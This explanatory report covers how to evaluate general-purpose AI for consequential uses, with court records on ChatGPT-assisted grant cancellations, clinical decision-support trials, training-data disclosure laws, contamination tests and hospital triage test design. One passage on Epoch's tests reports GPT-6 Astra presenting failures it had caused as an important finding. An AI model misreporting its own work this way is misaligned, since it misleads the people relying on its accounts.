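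None of these grounds depends on ChatGPT's accuracy. The government had argued that the grantees could not sue as a group because the court would have to check whether each grant's DEI label was right. The judge replied that the labels' accuracy did not matter, because officials marked a grant for cancellation once it had the label, right or wrong. Her reasoning would apply equally if the classifier had been perfect or if officials had sorted the grants by hand.

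She wrote that many of the labels were wrong, and the examples support her. But the examples were chosen to show how incoherent the process was, so they do not provide an error rate. Calculating one would require defining DEI, drawing a random sample of the grants, and having qualified people label them without seeing ChatGPT's answers. The NEH staff ratings are the closest thing to such labels, and ChatGPT contradicted them whenever it answered "Yes" to a grant the staff had marked "not applicable". But the staff were applying broad terms from the president's orders, and their ratings could also contain mistakes.

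It is also unclear how many grants ChatGPT's answers affected. The judge counted 1,057 grants that officials had marked as related to DEI and cancelled for that reason alone. They cancelled most of the others simply because the Biden administration had awarded them. A "No" from ChatGPT therefore offered little protection, although Cavanaugh testified that a "Yes" ruled out keeping a grant.

The judgment orders the government to withdraw the cancellations but not to pay the money immediately. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On 5 August, the trial court ordered that 2.5% of the funds be set aside for possible lawyers' fees, and the case was still open later that month. In November, the US Supreme Court declined to hear a related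 case about University of California research grants, CBS News reported in *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The refusal sets no precedent for the humanities grants.

### Advice to clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, used a general model much more carefully. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' work during a visit. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year's supervised internship.

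When a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the record so far to GPT-4o in the background. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow means there is advice the clinician can open or ignore, and red is a warning the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician makes every decision and can leave a red warning unresolved.

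Penda did not train GPT-4o on its own cases, but this was not strictly zero-shot use. The prompt contained a summary of the relevant Kenyan guidelines, definitions of each category and worked examples of green, yellow and red responses. Staff also adjusted the prompt after watching it in use. For example, early versions gave too many red warnings about missing details of a patient's history, so staff relaxed that threshold but kept missing vital signs as grounds for a red warning. Penda's staff had spent months deciding what counted as a serious error, while Fox's prompt let the model decide what was DEI.

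#### Design and results

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to an effectively random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The comparison covered 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to 49 clinicians without it. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits on five-point scales, without knowing which clinicians had the tool or that the study concerned AI. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

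Korom and colleagues report both the relative reduction in errors, $r$, and the number needed to treat (NNT), which here is the number of visits with the tool for each error avoided. If $p_0$ is the error rate without the tool and $p_1$ the rate with it, then

$$r = \frac{p_0 - p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{NNT} = \frac{1}{p_0 - p_1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_0 = \frac{1}{r \times \text{NNT}}$$

The last formula recovers the approximate error rates from the two published figures:

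| Type of error | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided | Implied error rate without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 | 28% and 19% |
| Investigations | 10% | 27.8 | 36% and 32% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 | 35% and 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 | 55% and 48% |

These are meaningful improvements, but the physicians still found a treatment error in almost half of the visits with the tool. The benefit may also be smaller in health systems where clinicians already make fewer errors.

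In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The calls reached patients from about 38% of visits. A simple calculation from these numbers gives a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a reduction of one point. Many people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so an effect on recovery is hard to detect.

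#### Other explanations for the improvement

The physicians judged only the written records. A tool that reminds clinicians to record a symptom will make the history look more complete, even if they had already asked about it. This may explain part of the 32% reduction in history-taking errors, the largest of the four reductions. It is less likely to explain the fall in treatment errors, because those ratings concern what the clinician prescribed or arranged.

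During the first month, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved only slightly less often than the comparison group, for whom the software recorded warnings without displaying them. Penda then began coaching the clinicians with the tool, appointed colleagues to promote it, and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers at resolving warnings. The effect grew after Penda introduced this help, which the comparison group did not receive. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching, so a hospital that only installed the software might see a smaller improvement.

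The number of visits also makes the evidence look more precise than it is. Penda allocated clinicians and not patients, and visits to the same clinician tend to resemble each other. If each clinician contributes $m$ rated visits and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the effective number of visits falls by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is about 53. If the correlation were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, the factor would be 3.6, and the 5,666 rated visits would contain about as much information as 1,600 independent visits.

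OpenAI had a commercial interest in a good result. It funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who rated the visits, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. The raters did not know who had the tool, which protects against bias in their ratings but not against bias in choosing which outcomes to measure or emphasise. The paper does include the lack of a significant effect on patients among its main findings.

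Ratings of the visits by GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors and a 19% reduction in diagnostic errors, while the physicians' ratings showed reductions of 13% and 16%. This difference is a reason for caution when using one model to grade another's work.

Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. Such reports include only problems that someone notices and connects with the tool, so they are more likely to reveal obvious accidents than a slight increase in unnecessary tests.

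### Members of the public using chatbots

Unlike clinicians, patients may not know which details of a case matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them to identify the underlying condition and decide what to do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source the person chose.

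The results depended on whether the models worked alone or with a person:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either task. In its summary of the study, the team goes further and advises that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

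The models had the medical knowledge to recognise most of the conditions, so gaps in their training data cannot be the main reason for the low scores in the first column. Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, according to a summary from Nature Asia (2026), and the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. A model tested alone received the whole scenario, whereas a participant might mention a headache but leave out that it had started suddenly, which could change the right answer.

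Even without a user, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, although they nearly always identified the condition. Deciding how urgently someone needs care is close to what a triage nurse does, so a hospital should not treat a high diagnosis score as evidence that a model can do triage.

All three models date from 2024, and several generations have followed. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, which would narrow the gap. The study also had many participants but only ten scenarios. Its results for those scenarios are fairly precise, but the scenarios may not represent the problems people bring to a chatbot. The participants were not ill, and a person in pain might describe the symptoms more fully than someone who has read about them, or might be too frightened to describe them well.

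Both this study and the one in Nairobi used GPT-4o, with very different results. In Nairobi, software automatically sent the clinician's notes to the model with a prompt Penda had written for that purpose. The British participants had to decide for themselves what to type and how to interpret the reply. The tasks also differed, so the two studies cannot show which of these differences mattered most. They do show that neither group of users could have predicted their results from a score for GPT-4o alone.

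### What court records and trials can establish

A court can obtain evidence that researchers cannot. The government first gave McMahon 27 documents, which contained no sign of AI use. After she ordered a wider search, it produced about 3,700 more, which revealed that officials had used ChatGPT. Together with sworn testimony, the documents show what Fox asked, what ChatGPT answered and what happened to the grants. But few uses of a model lead to a lawsuit, and those that do are likely to be among the worst, so the case can't be used to estimate how common such practices are.

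The record also lacks a comparison group. Before using ChatGPT, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for terms such as "equality", "citizenship" and "melting pot" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He might have cancelled many of the same projects without AI. The court did not need to settle this, since either method would have been unlawful, but it affects how much of the harm can be attributed to using a general model.

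Other changes in an organisation can easily distort a before-and-after estimate of a tool's effect. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based reminders to its patient records, and within a year its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose to over 90%, from a national baseline of 40%. Penda was also making other efforts to improve quality at the time, so the rise does not show how much the reminders contributed. In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who worked in the same clinics during the same months, so a general improvement at Penda would have affected both groups and could not explain the difference between them.

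Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start, but it does not make the setting realistic. Bean and colleagues could score every answer because they had written scenarios with known conditions. At Penda the patients were real, so nobody knew the correct diagnosis for certain and the physicians had to judge it from the notes. A trial with real patients and a firm outcome, such as death or admission to hospital, would avoid both problems, but serious outcomes are rare in primary care, so the trial would need to be very large.

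A trial also measures an average effect, so a tool that reduces diagnostic errors by 16% overall might still increase them for a small group of patients. To detect this, researchers would need enough visits from that group or a counterfactual audit of the model's advice.

Court records and trials, like audits, do not identify the training data behind an answer. At Penda, good advice could have come from the guidelines in the prompt or from medical text that GPT-4o had already learned, and the physicians' ratings would have been the same either way. Running the tool without the guidelines would show how much they added, but not which training documents supplied the rest. AI Consult can work with any general model, but Korom and colleagues measured its effect only with GPT-4o, so a clinic that switches to another model cannot assume the same benefit.

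## What outsiders can learn about undisclosed training data

Outsiders can read what the developer has published about a model's training data, or try to infer what the data contains from the model's behaviour.

### What developers choose to publish

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored major AI companies on their openness since 2023. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies one point for each of 100 pieces of information they disclosed. The average score was 41, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

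The 17-point fall exaggerates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rewrote the indicators, made several of them harder to meet, and added four companies, which averaged only 21.5. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Still, seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, and only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

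Twenty of the indicators cover how the company acquired and processed its training data, how large the data is, which languages and subjects it includes, and whether any third party has access to it. Most companies score poorly on acquisition and on the properties of the data, as they did in earlier years. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to measure its model's abilities.

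A company could earn a perfect score without disclosing much of what a hospital needs to know. For licensed, synthetic and several other types of data, the indicators cover only the five largest sources. The company could name all of these without revealing whether its training data includes ten documents about a rare disease or ten thousand.

Companies that let anyone download a model's parameters, or weights, do not necessarily disclose its training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, and they scored 32 and 26. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Most models with public training data, such as Pythia and OLMo, come from research groups.

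### The EU's public summaries

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers have until August 2027 to do this for models already on the market by then. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, a six-page form in three parts. Developers first identify themselves and the model, then describe the types of data in broad terms. Next, they list their sources under separate headings for public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped websites, they name the top 10% of domains by volume of content, or fewer if the company is small. The last part covers how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

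The summaries are mainly meant to help people such as authors enforce their rights, so the Act requires broad coverage rather than technical detail. Developers give the size of their data only in wide bands and, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, need to disclose less about licensed data. The Commission will not audit the content itself, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A hospital might learn from a summary that the developer scraped a certain medical website, but not how many of its pages remained after filtering or which diseases they covered.

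Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the first public summaries of training content for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models against 242 criteria in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In January 2026 they found four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public model, was the best. Microsoft's document scored 33% for transparency. In the field for whether the developer trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

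A good grade means that a developer filled in the form well, but the summary may still reveal little about the data. The image company Bria AI scored 87% for transparency and 95% for usefulness with a summary that describes only licensed data, for which the form requires few details. The summary for SmolLM3 covers a model adapted from an earlier one but gives no details of the earlier model's data. A hospital could face the same problem if its supplier had adapted another company's model.

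Larger developers began to comply later in 2026. By the middle of the year, the blogger Maynard had found completed templates for 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. In August, when the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 public summaries and 20 missing ones in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. By then the lab had also found pages with summaries from Anthropic and Mistral, but only after a long manual search.

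The AI Accountability Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash among the models for which the lab could find no training data summary. Some summaries may exist on pages the lab missed, but a hospital would probably miss them too. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

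### California's AB 2013

California's law AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released to the public there since 2022. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics that developers must address on their websites. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the data was collected, any cleaning or processing, and whether the data includes personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data. The law requires only a "high-level summary", allows estimates for datasets that keep changing, and does not expressly require a list of individual works.

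OpenAI met its disclosure requirement with a single account of the training data used across its systems. The account lists broad groups of sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the start of collection at around 2018. It is too general to help anyone compare two OpenAI models for the same task.

xAI also published a summary in broad terms, but sued to block the law. It argues that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, and that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which helps people judge where a system's biases or limitations might come from. A federal judge refused to suspend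 the law in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. Its ruling could also affect other transparency laws, Lawfare notes, because it may settle how strictly courts review such requirements under the First Amendment.

Copyright lawsuits can force developers to disclose training data in more detail, but the disclosure may still be incomplete. In one case, Meta identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge told Meta's lawyer that this "seems rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. A hospital reading a voluntary summary is even less able to check whether it is complete.

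### Testing whether a document was in the corpus

Membership inference tests whether a particular document was in a model's training set. Training raises the probability a model assigns to its training text, so an unusually high probability is a sign that the document was in the training set.

In 2023, Weijia Shi and colleagues proposed a simple test of this kind, Min-K% Prob, in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. The tester runs a text $x$ through the model and records the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. The tester then keeps only the least probable tokens, typically the lowest 20%, and averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

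$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $S$ is the set of tokens the tester kept. Unseen text tends to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probabilities, while training on a text makes even its odd words somewhat more probable. Suppose a publisher tests a sentence of ten tokens from its drug handbook, and the two least probable tokens have probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04. The score is the average of their logarithms, -4.61 and -3.22, which is -3.91. If the probabilities were 0.001 and 0.004, the score would be -6.21. With a threshold of -5, the publisher would conclude that the model was trained on the sentence in the first case but not in the second.

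Shi and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles, using old articles as the training texts and articles about recent events as the unseen texts. On average, a training text had a 0.72 chance of scoring higher than an unseen one, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

That figure turned out to be misleading. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tested five methods, including Min-K% Prob, on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers kept part of its corpus out of training, so the study could compare seen and unseen documents from the same sources. In most settings, the methods did barely better than guessing. The earlier tests had partly detected the age of the articles, since a model assigns low probability to new names and events whether or not it trained on other articles from the same source. *Blind Baselines Beat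 Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) separated seen from unseen texts on several such benchmarks better than the published methods did, without using the model.

One document has very little effect on a model that trains on hundreds of billions of tokens and processes most documents only about once. How easily the model predicts a text depends far more on the text itself than on whether it was in the training data. A standard consent form that the model never trained on is easier to predict than an unusual case report that it did train on. Seen and unseen texts also overlap, because a news article outside the corpus may share whole paragraphs with articles inside it.

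A tester can correct for the difficulty of a text by training other models with and without it and comparing the probabilities they assign to it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Jamie Hayes and colleagues did this on a large scale, with models of up to a billion parameters, but the score stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. An outsider could not afford even this test for a leading commercial model.

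Testing many documents together works better than testing them one at a time. Suppose the chance that a seen document outscores an unseen one is only 0.52. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, seen documents score about 0.07 standard deviations higher on average. With 5,000 independent documents in each group, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2/5{,}000} = 0.02$ standard deviations, so the gap is about 3.5 standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Pratyush Maini and colleagues used this principle to correctly distinguish the training portions of the Pile from the held-out ones. But the tester needs unseen documents that match the suspected ones in every other way. A publisher may have unpublished drafts, but a hospital rarely has anything comparable.

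These tests also require the probability that the model assigns to a text the tester chooses. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) know of no closed model that has provided this since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now retired. Even from a successful test, a hospital would learn little about how well the model triages patients, because a model does not necessarily learn what a document in its training data contains.

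### Contamination, dates and stand-in corpora

Evaluators have a more specific reason to look inside a corpus, which is to find out whether it contained their test. If the test has a fixed published order, they can use the order as evidence. A model that has never seen the test has no reason to find the published order more probable than any other. Yonatan Oren and colleagues built a method on this idea in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* in 2023. The evaluator computes the probability of the whole test in its published order, then in $m$ random orders. If $r$ of the random orders are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

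$$p = \frac{1+r}{1+m}$$

If the model assigns the published order of the questions a higher probability than all 99 random orders, for example, $p$ is 0.01. In experiments, the method could detect tests of 1,000 questions that appeared only a few times in the corpus. Unlike membership tests on single documents, it controls the rate of false alarms without any knowledge of the corpus. But it misses questions that the corpus contains in paraphrased form or in a different order, and it needs probabilities that developers of closed models withhold.

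Evaluators of closed models can instead give the model the first half of a test question and ask it to write the rest. Shahriar Golchin and Mihai Surdeanu developed this approach in *Time Travel in LLMs* in 2023 and found signs that GPT-4 had been trained on three of the seven datasets they examined. A word-for-word completion is strong evidence of contamination when the wording is hard to guess. Failure is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the question, because it may have learned the answer without the wording, or post-training may have discouraged it from reproducing texts. A hospital could try this test on the handbook's public triage cases, but writing new cases avoids contamination.

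Outsiders also need to know how old the training data is, since a model may recommend a treatment that doctors have since abandoned. Developers usually state when their training data ends, but that date does not apply equally to every source. *Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) tested open models on successive versions of the same Wikipedia articles and found that the version to which a model assigned the highest probability was often much older than the stated cutoff. New web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and the programs that remove duplicates often miss copies that differ slightly. A hospital can make a rough check on a closed model by asking about recommendations that changed on known dates. If the model gives the old dose of a drug even though the guideline changed three years before the stated cutoff, the hospital cannot rely on that cutoff to tell how current the model's advice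 is.

Researchers can also estimate what is in a closed model's training data by searching a public corpus as a stand-in. This is most reasonable for material from the open web, because the same concepts tend to be common in different web collections, as Udandarao and colleagues found for images. A disease that is rare in several public corpora is probably also rare in the web text used to train a commercial model.

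Stand-ins are much less informative about everything else. The partner, user and synthetic data in OpenAI's summary may not appear in any public crawl. A stand-in that hardly mentions a disease would give the same count for two developers with very different coverage of it. One could have good coverage because it had licensed a library of medical textbooks, while the other could have almost none because it had filtered out medical text, as Rathi and Radford did in their experiment.

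### Whether approval should depend on seeing the data

Researchers disagree about how much an evaluator needs to know about how a model was built. Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models are unsuitable for most research meant to draw conclusions about a model's future behaviour. A developer can change or withdraw a closed model at any time. On one test of identifying prime numbers, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Hidden instructions, filters and search tools may also produce a result that researchers credit to the language model. For a use such as diagnosis, a closed model's text output does not show how much probability the model gave to the second most likely disease.

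They consider downloadable weights enough to measure a model's performance or compare it with another's, even without the training data. Researchers need the training data to explain a behaviour by what the model learned from, and an unknown overlap between training and test data can undermine even a simple score. They also accept closed models for showing that something is possible. By their standard, a good triage score from a closed model proves that a system can do that well on those cases, but gives no assurance about the version a hospital uses next year.

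Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, start from the decision to deploy a system. Societies let surgeons operate without a theory of how each surgeon's brain reaches a decision, they point out, because examinations, supervised practice, monitoring and liability provide other grounds for trust. They would approve an AI system for one specific use if it met six conditions: a defined domain, outputs that someone can check, monitoring after release, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing approval. If $v_i$ is 1 when condition $i$ is met and 0 when it isn't, the overall result is

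$$\text{VC}_{\min} = \min(v_1, \ldots, v_6)$$

so a single missing condition blocks approval, however strong the others are. They oppose making an explanation of the model's internal mechanisms the deciding condition, partly because such explanations may not lead to better results. In one clinical study they cite, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal states and how well the model's answers reflected it.

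This argument was made against the demand to explain mechanisms, but it extends fairly naturally to the demand to see training data. A patient can judge a surgeon by results without knowing which textbooks the surgeon read. But the comparison also supports disclosure. Licensing boards know what medical schools teach and which operations a trainee has practised. An exam samples only a small part of medicine, and the known curriculum is a reason to expect competence in the rest. A hospital using a model trained on undisclosed data has test results but lacks this reason to expect competence beyond what was tested.

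Much of the disagreement comes from different aims. Michaelov and colleagues want conclusions about models that other researchers can build on, while Konrad and colleagues want to decide on one use in one place. But a hospital that approves a model for triage is also predicting how the model will rate patients who were not in the test, and the test may provide no evidence about some of them.

### A rare disease missing from the test set

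Suppose a dangerous disease accounts for one in 10,000 emergency visits, and a hospital tests a model on 2,000 past visits chosen at random. The chance that none of them involves the disease is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{2{,}000} \approx 0.82$$

If the model rates every patient with this disease as not urgent, the hospital will most likely see no sign of it. Even if the sample includes one such patient, the error will lower overall accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

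The hospital could meet all six of Konrad and colleagues' conditions and still have this gap. The patients are within the approved domain and someone can check each rating, but nobody has checked one for this disease. Monitoring would eventually help, but a hospital with 50,000 emergency visits a year would see about five cases in that time, and it would discover the problem only after the model had put some of those patients at risk.

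Someone with access to the corpus could look for such gaps in advance. The Orphanet database lists more than 6,000 rare diseases, and a developer could count the documents that mention each one. If a disease that needs treatment within an hour appears in 40 documents, while similar diseases appear in thousands, the hospital would have good reason to write test cases for it. The hospital would still need to run those tests, because document counts predict individual results poorly. Searching the corpus also would not reveal traits like those that passed between models through lists of numbers.

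An evaluator without the corpus could also work through the Orphanet list, ask emergency physicians which diseases are most dangerous to miss, and use counts from a public corpus to help rank them. For diseases that the developer covered only through web text, this would probably identify most of the gaps that the real corpus would reveal. Access to the real corpus helps most where licensed textbooks, synthetic cases or filters make it differ from the public web, because outsiders cannot estimate those differences. This example supports Konrad and colleagues' view that performance on relevant cases should decide approval, but it also shows why they need to add a condition about which cases the hospital must test. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge that openness alone would not solve this, since an open model does not guarantee a well-chosen test.

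*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Vyoma Raman and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing fairness work between developers and the organisations that deploy their models. Developers would study how their choices in building a model affect fairness, or at least reveal enough for outside researchers to do so. Deployers are closer to the people the model affects, so they would evaluate it in their own setting and disclose information about its users. The proposal concerns fairness, but the same division would suit rare diseases. The developer would report document counts by disease, which it could do without releasing the documents, and the hospital would use them to choose its test cases. Neither the EU's template nor AB 2013 requires these counts, so for now a hospital would have to ask for them in its contract.

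## Designing a test for the intended use

In *Consequential decision making and general-purpose AI*, a 2025 presentation to Colorado legislators, the Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian argued that a general model should make decisions affecting people's lives, opportunities or access to services only if someone can evaluate it reliably and reproducibly for the specific task, with a clear understanding of the inputs it will receive. He said the organisation using the model must also be accountable, for example by explaining its decisions and giving people a way to challenge them.

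Venkatasubramanian argues in the same slides that evaluators can already test task-specific systems in this way. One of his examples is a system that predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years of a first report. An evaluator can check how many children did. He doubts that general models can meet the same standard, and states that nobody can evaluate them for a specific task. He sees a place for them where the stakes are low (summarising documents), where people can verify the output independently (programming), or where a wider system of accountability exists (drug discovery). He adds that research is ongoing.

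His doubts matter less once a hospital fixes the model's role, for example by using one prompt and one model version to rate only adults arriving at the hospital's emergency department. The test then has a clear target and can be repeated. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Validating Claims About AI* that testing a model on one specific task is much easier than testing it for an abstract skill such as reasoning.

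Specifying the intended use only partly limits the inputs, because nurses write the main complaint in their own words. The hospital also learns nothing about the training data by specifying the use, so the choice of test cases matters more than it would for a system trained on known local records.

### Why a benchmark rank is not enough

Models that score about the same on a public ranking can perform differently on specific work, so a hospital that picks the top-ranked model still needs its own test. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Graded by hand against the standard for employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points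 below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the full standard.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which the two leading models also scored 65%. That score is the share of grading criteria a model met, and some criteria matter far more than others. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

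Epoch had also removed a simple charting task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Removing tasks that models can do lowers the average, so the scores don't measure how much of Epoch's work AI could take over. The scores come from one employer and a small range of tasks. The 17-point gap shows that two models with nearly the same rank can differ considerably at a particular job, but it isn't evidence of which model is better at triage.

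Benchmarks often measure something narrower than their names suggest. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Benchmarks published since then may be better.

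The AIME, an American mathematics competition also used to test language models, bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean, Kearns and colleagues point out that a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar point about GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult questions of this kind, but not that it can reason like a scientist. Researchers nevertheless tend to report benchmark scores as if they were the abilities themselves, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

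Benchmarks are still useful for deciding which models a hospital should test. A model that does badly on every medical benchmark is probably not worth testing.

### The decision and the cost of each error

The hospital should begin by writing down what the model's output will change. A rating used only to reorder the waiting list needs a different test from one used to send patients home. The hospital also has to define what counts as an error, including how to count a refusal or an answer of "uncertain". Uncertain answers take up time but may be harmless if the software passes those cases to a nurse, whereas they could be the worst errors if it puts those patients at the end of the queue.

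Errors in opposite directions rarely cost the same. Rating a patient as less urgent than they are (under-triage) can delay life-saving treatment, while over-triage takes staff away from others. If $p_u$ and $p_o$ are the rates of the two errors and $c_u$ and $c_o$ their costs, the average cost per patient is

$$C = c_u\,p_u + c_o\,p_o$$

Suppose model A under-triages 2% of patients and over-triages 20%, while model B does each to 5%. Model B is right for 90% of patients and model A for only 78%. But model A does less harm on average whenever an under-triage is more than five times as harmful as an over-triage, because $2c_u + 20c_o$ is then less than $5c_u + 5c_o$, where $c_u$ and $c_o$ are the harms of one under-triage and one over-triage. The clinicians should agree on the ratio of these harms before they see any results, so that they can't choose one that favours the model they already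 prefer.

### The operational profile

An operational profile describes the cases a system will meet in use and how often each kind occurs. Software engineers have used such profiles for decades, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models. If cases of kind $k$ make up a share $w_k$ of use and the model fails on a proportion $p_k$ of them, its overall failure rate is

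$$p = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

The same model can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the example of GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one reading comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user who asked 80% easier questions and 20% harder ones would get right answers about 84% of the time, compared with about 62% if the proportions were reversed.

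A study of nine IBM software products, which Zhao also cites, found that about a third of the faults were so rare in use that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of mistakes a team can provoke in a model is likewise a poor guide to how often staff will encounter them.

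For triage, the hospital can build most of the profile from the past year's visits. The profile would cover the mix of ages, complaints, languages and arrival times, as well as the abbreviations, spelling mistakes and missing measurements in the records. It should describe only the cases that will reach the model. If ambulance crews take the most seriously ill patients straight to a treatment room, a profile based on all visits would include patients the model will never rate.

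### Choosing and labelling the cases

The main test set should be a random sample of recent visits from this profile. Recent visits reflect current practice, and records created after the model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. The cases should also be private, because it is hard to rule out that the model trained on published ones, and published cases may be easier than real ones, as GPT-4o's results on the triage handbook suggested. The hospital needs a contract that stops the supplier from training on the test cases. Without one, the hospital may be able to use them only once.

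Local clinicians should supply the labels without seeing the model's answers. Two could independently rate each patient using only what the nurse knew when the patient arrived, with a third settling disagreements. They should record each patient's outcome separately, because a rating can be reasonable at the time and still turn out wrong. Using the original nurse's rating as the correct answer would take less work, but the model would be marked wrong whenever it corrected a nurse's mistake. A language model could grade more cases, but the hospital would first have to check its grades against the clinicians'. In the Nairobi study, GPT-4.1's grades showed larger improvements from the tool than the physicians' grades did.

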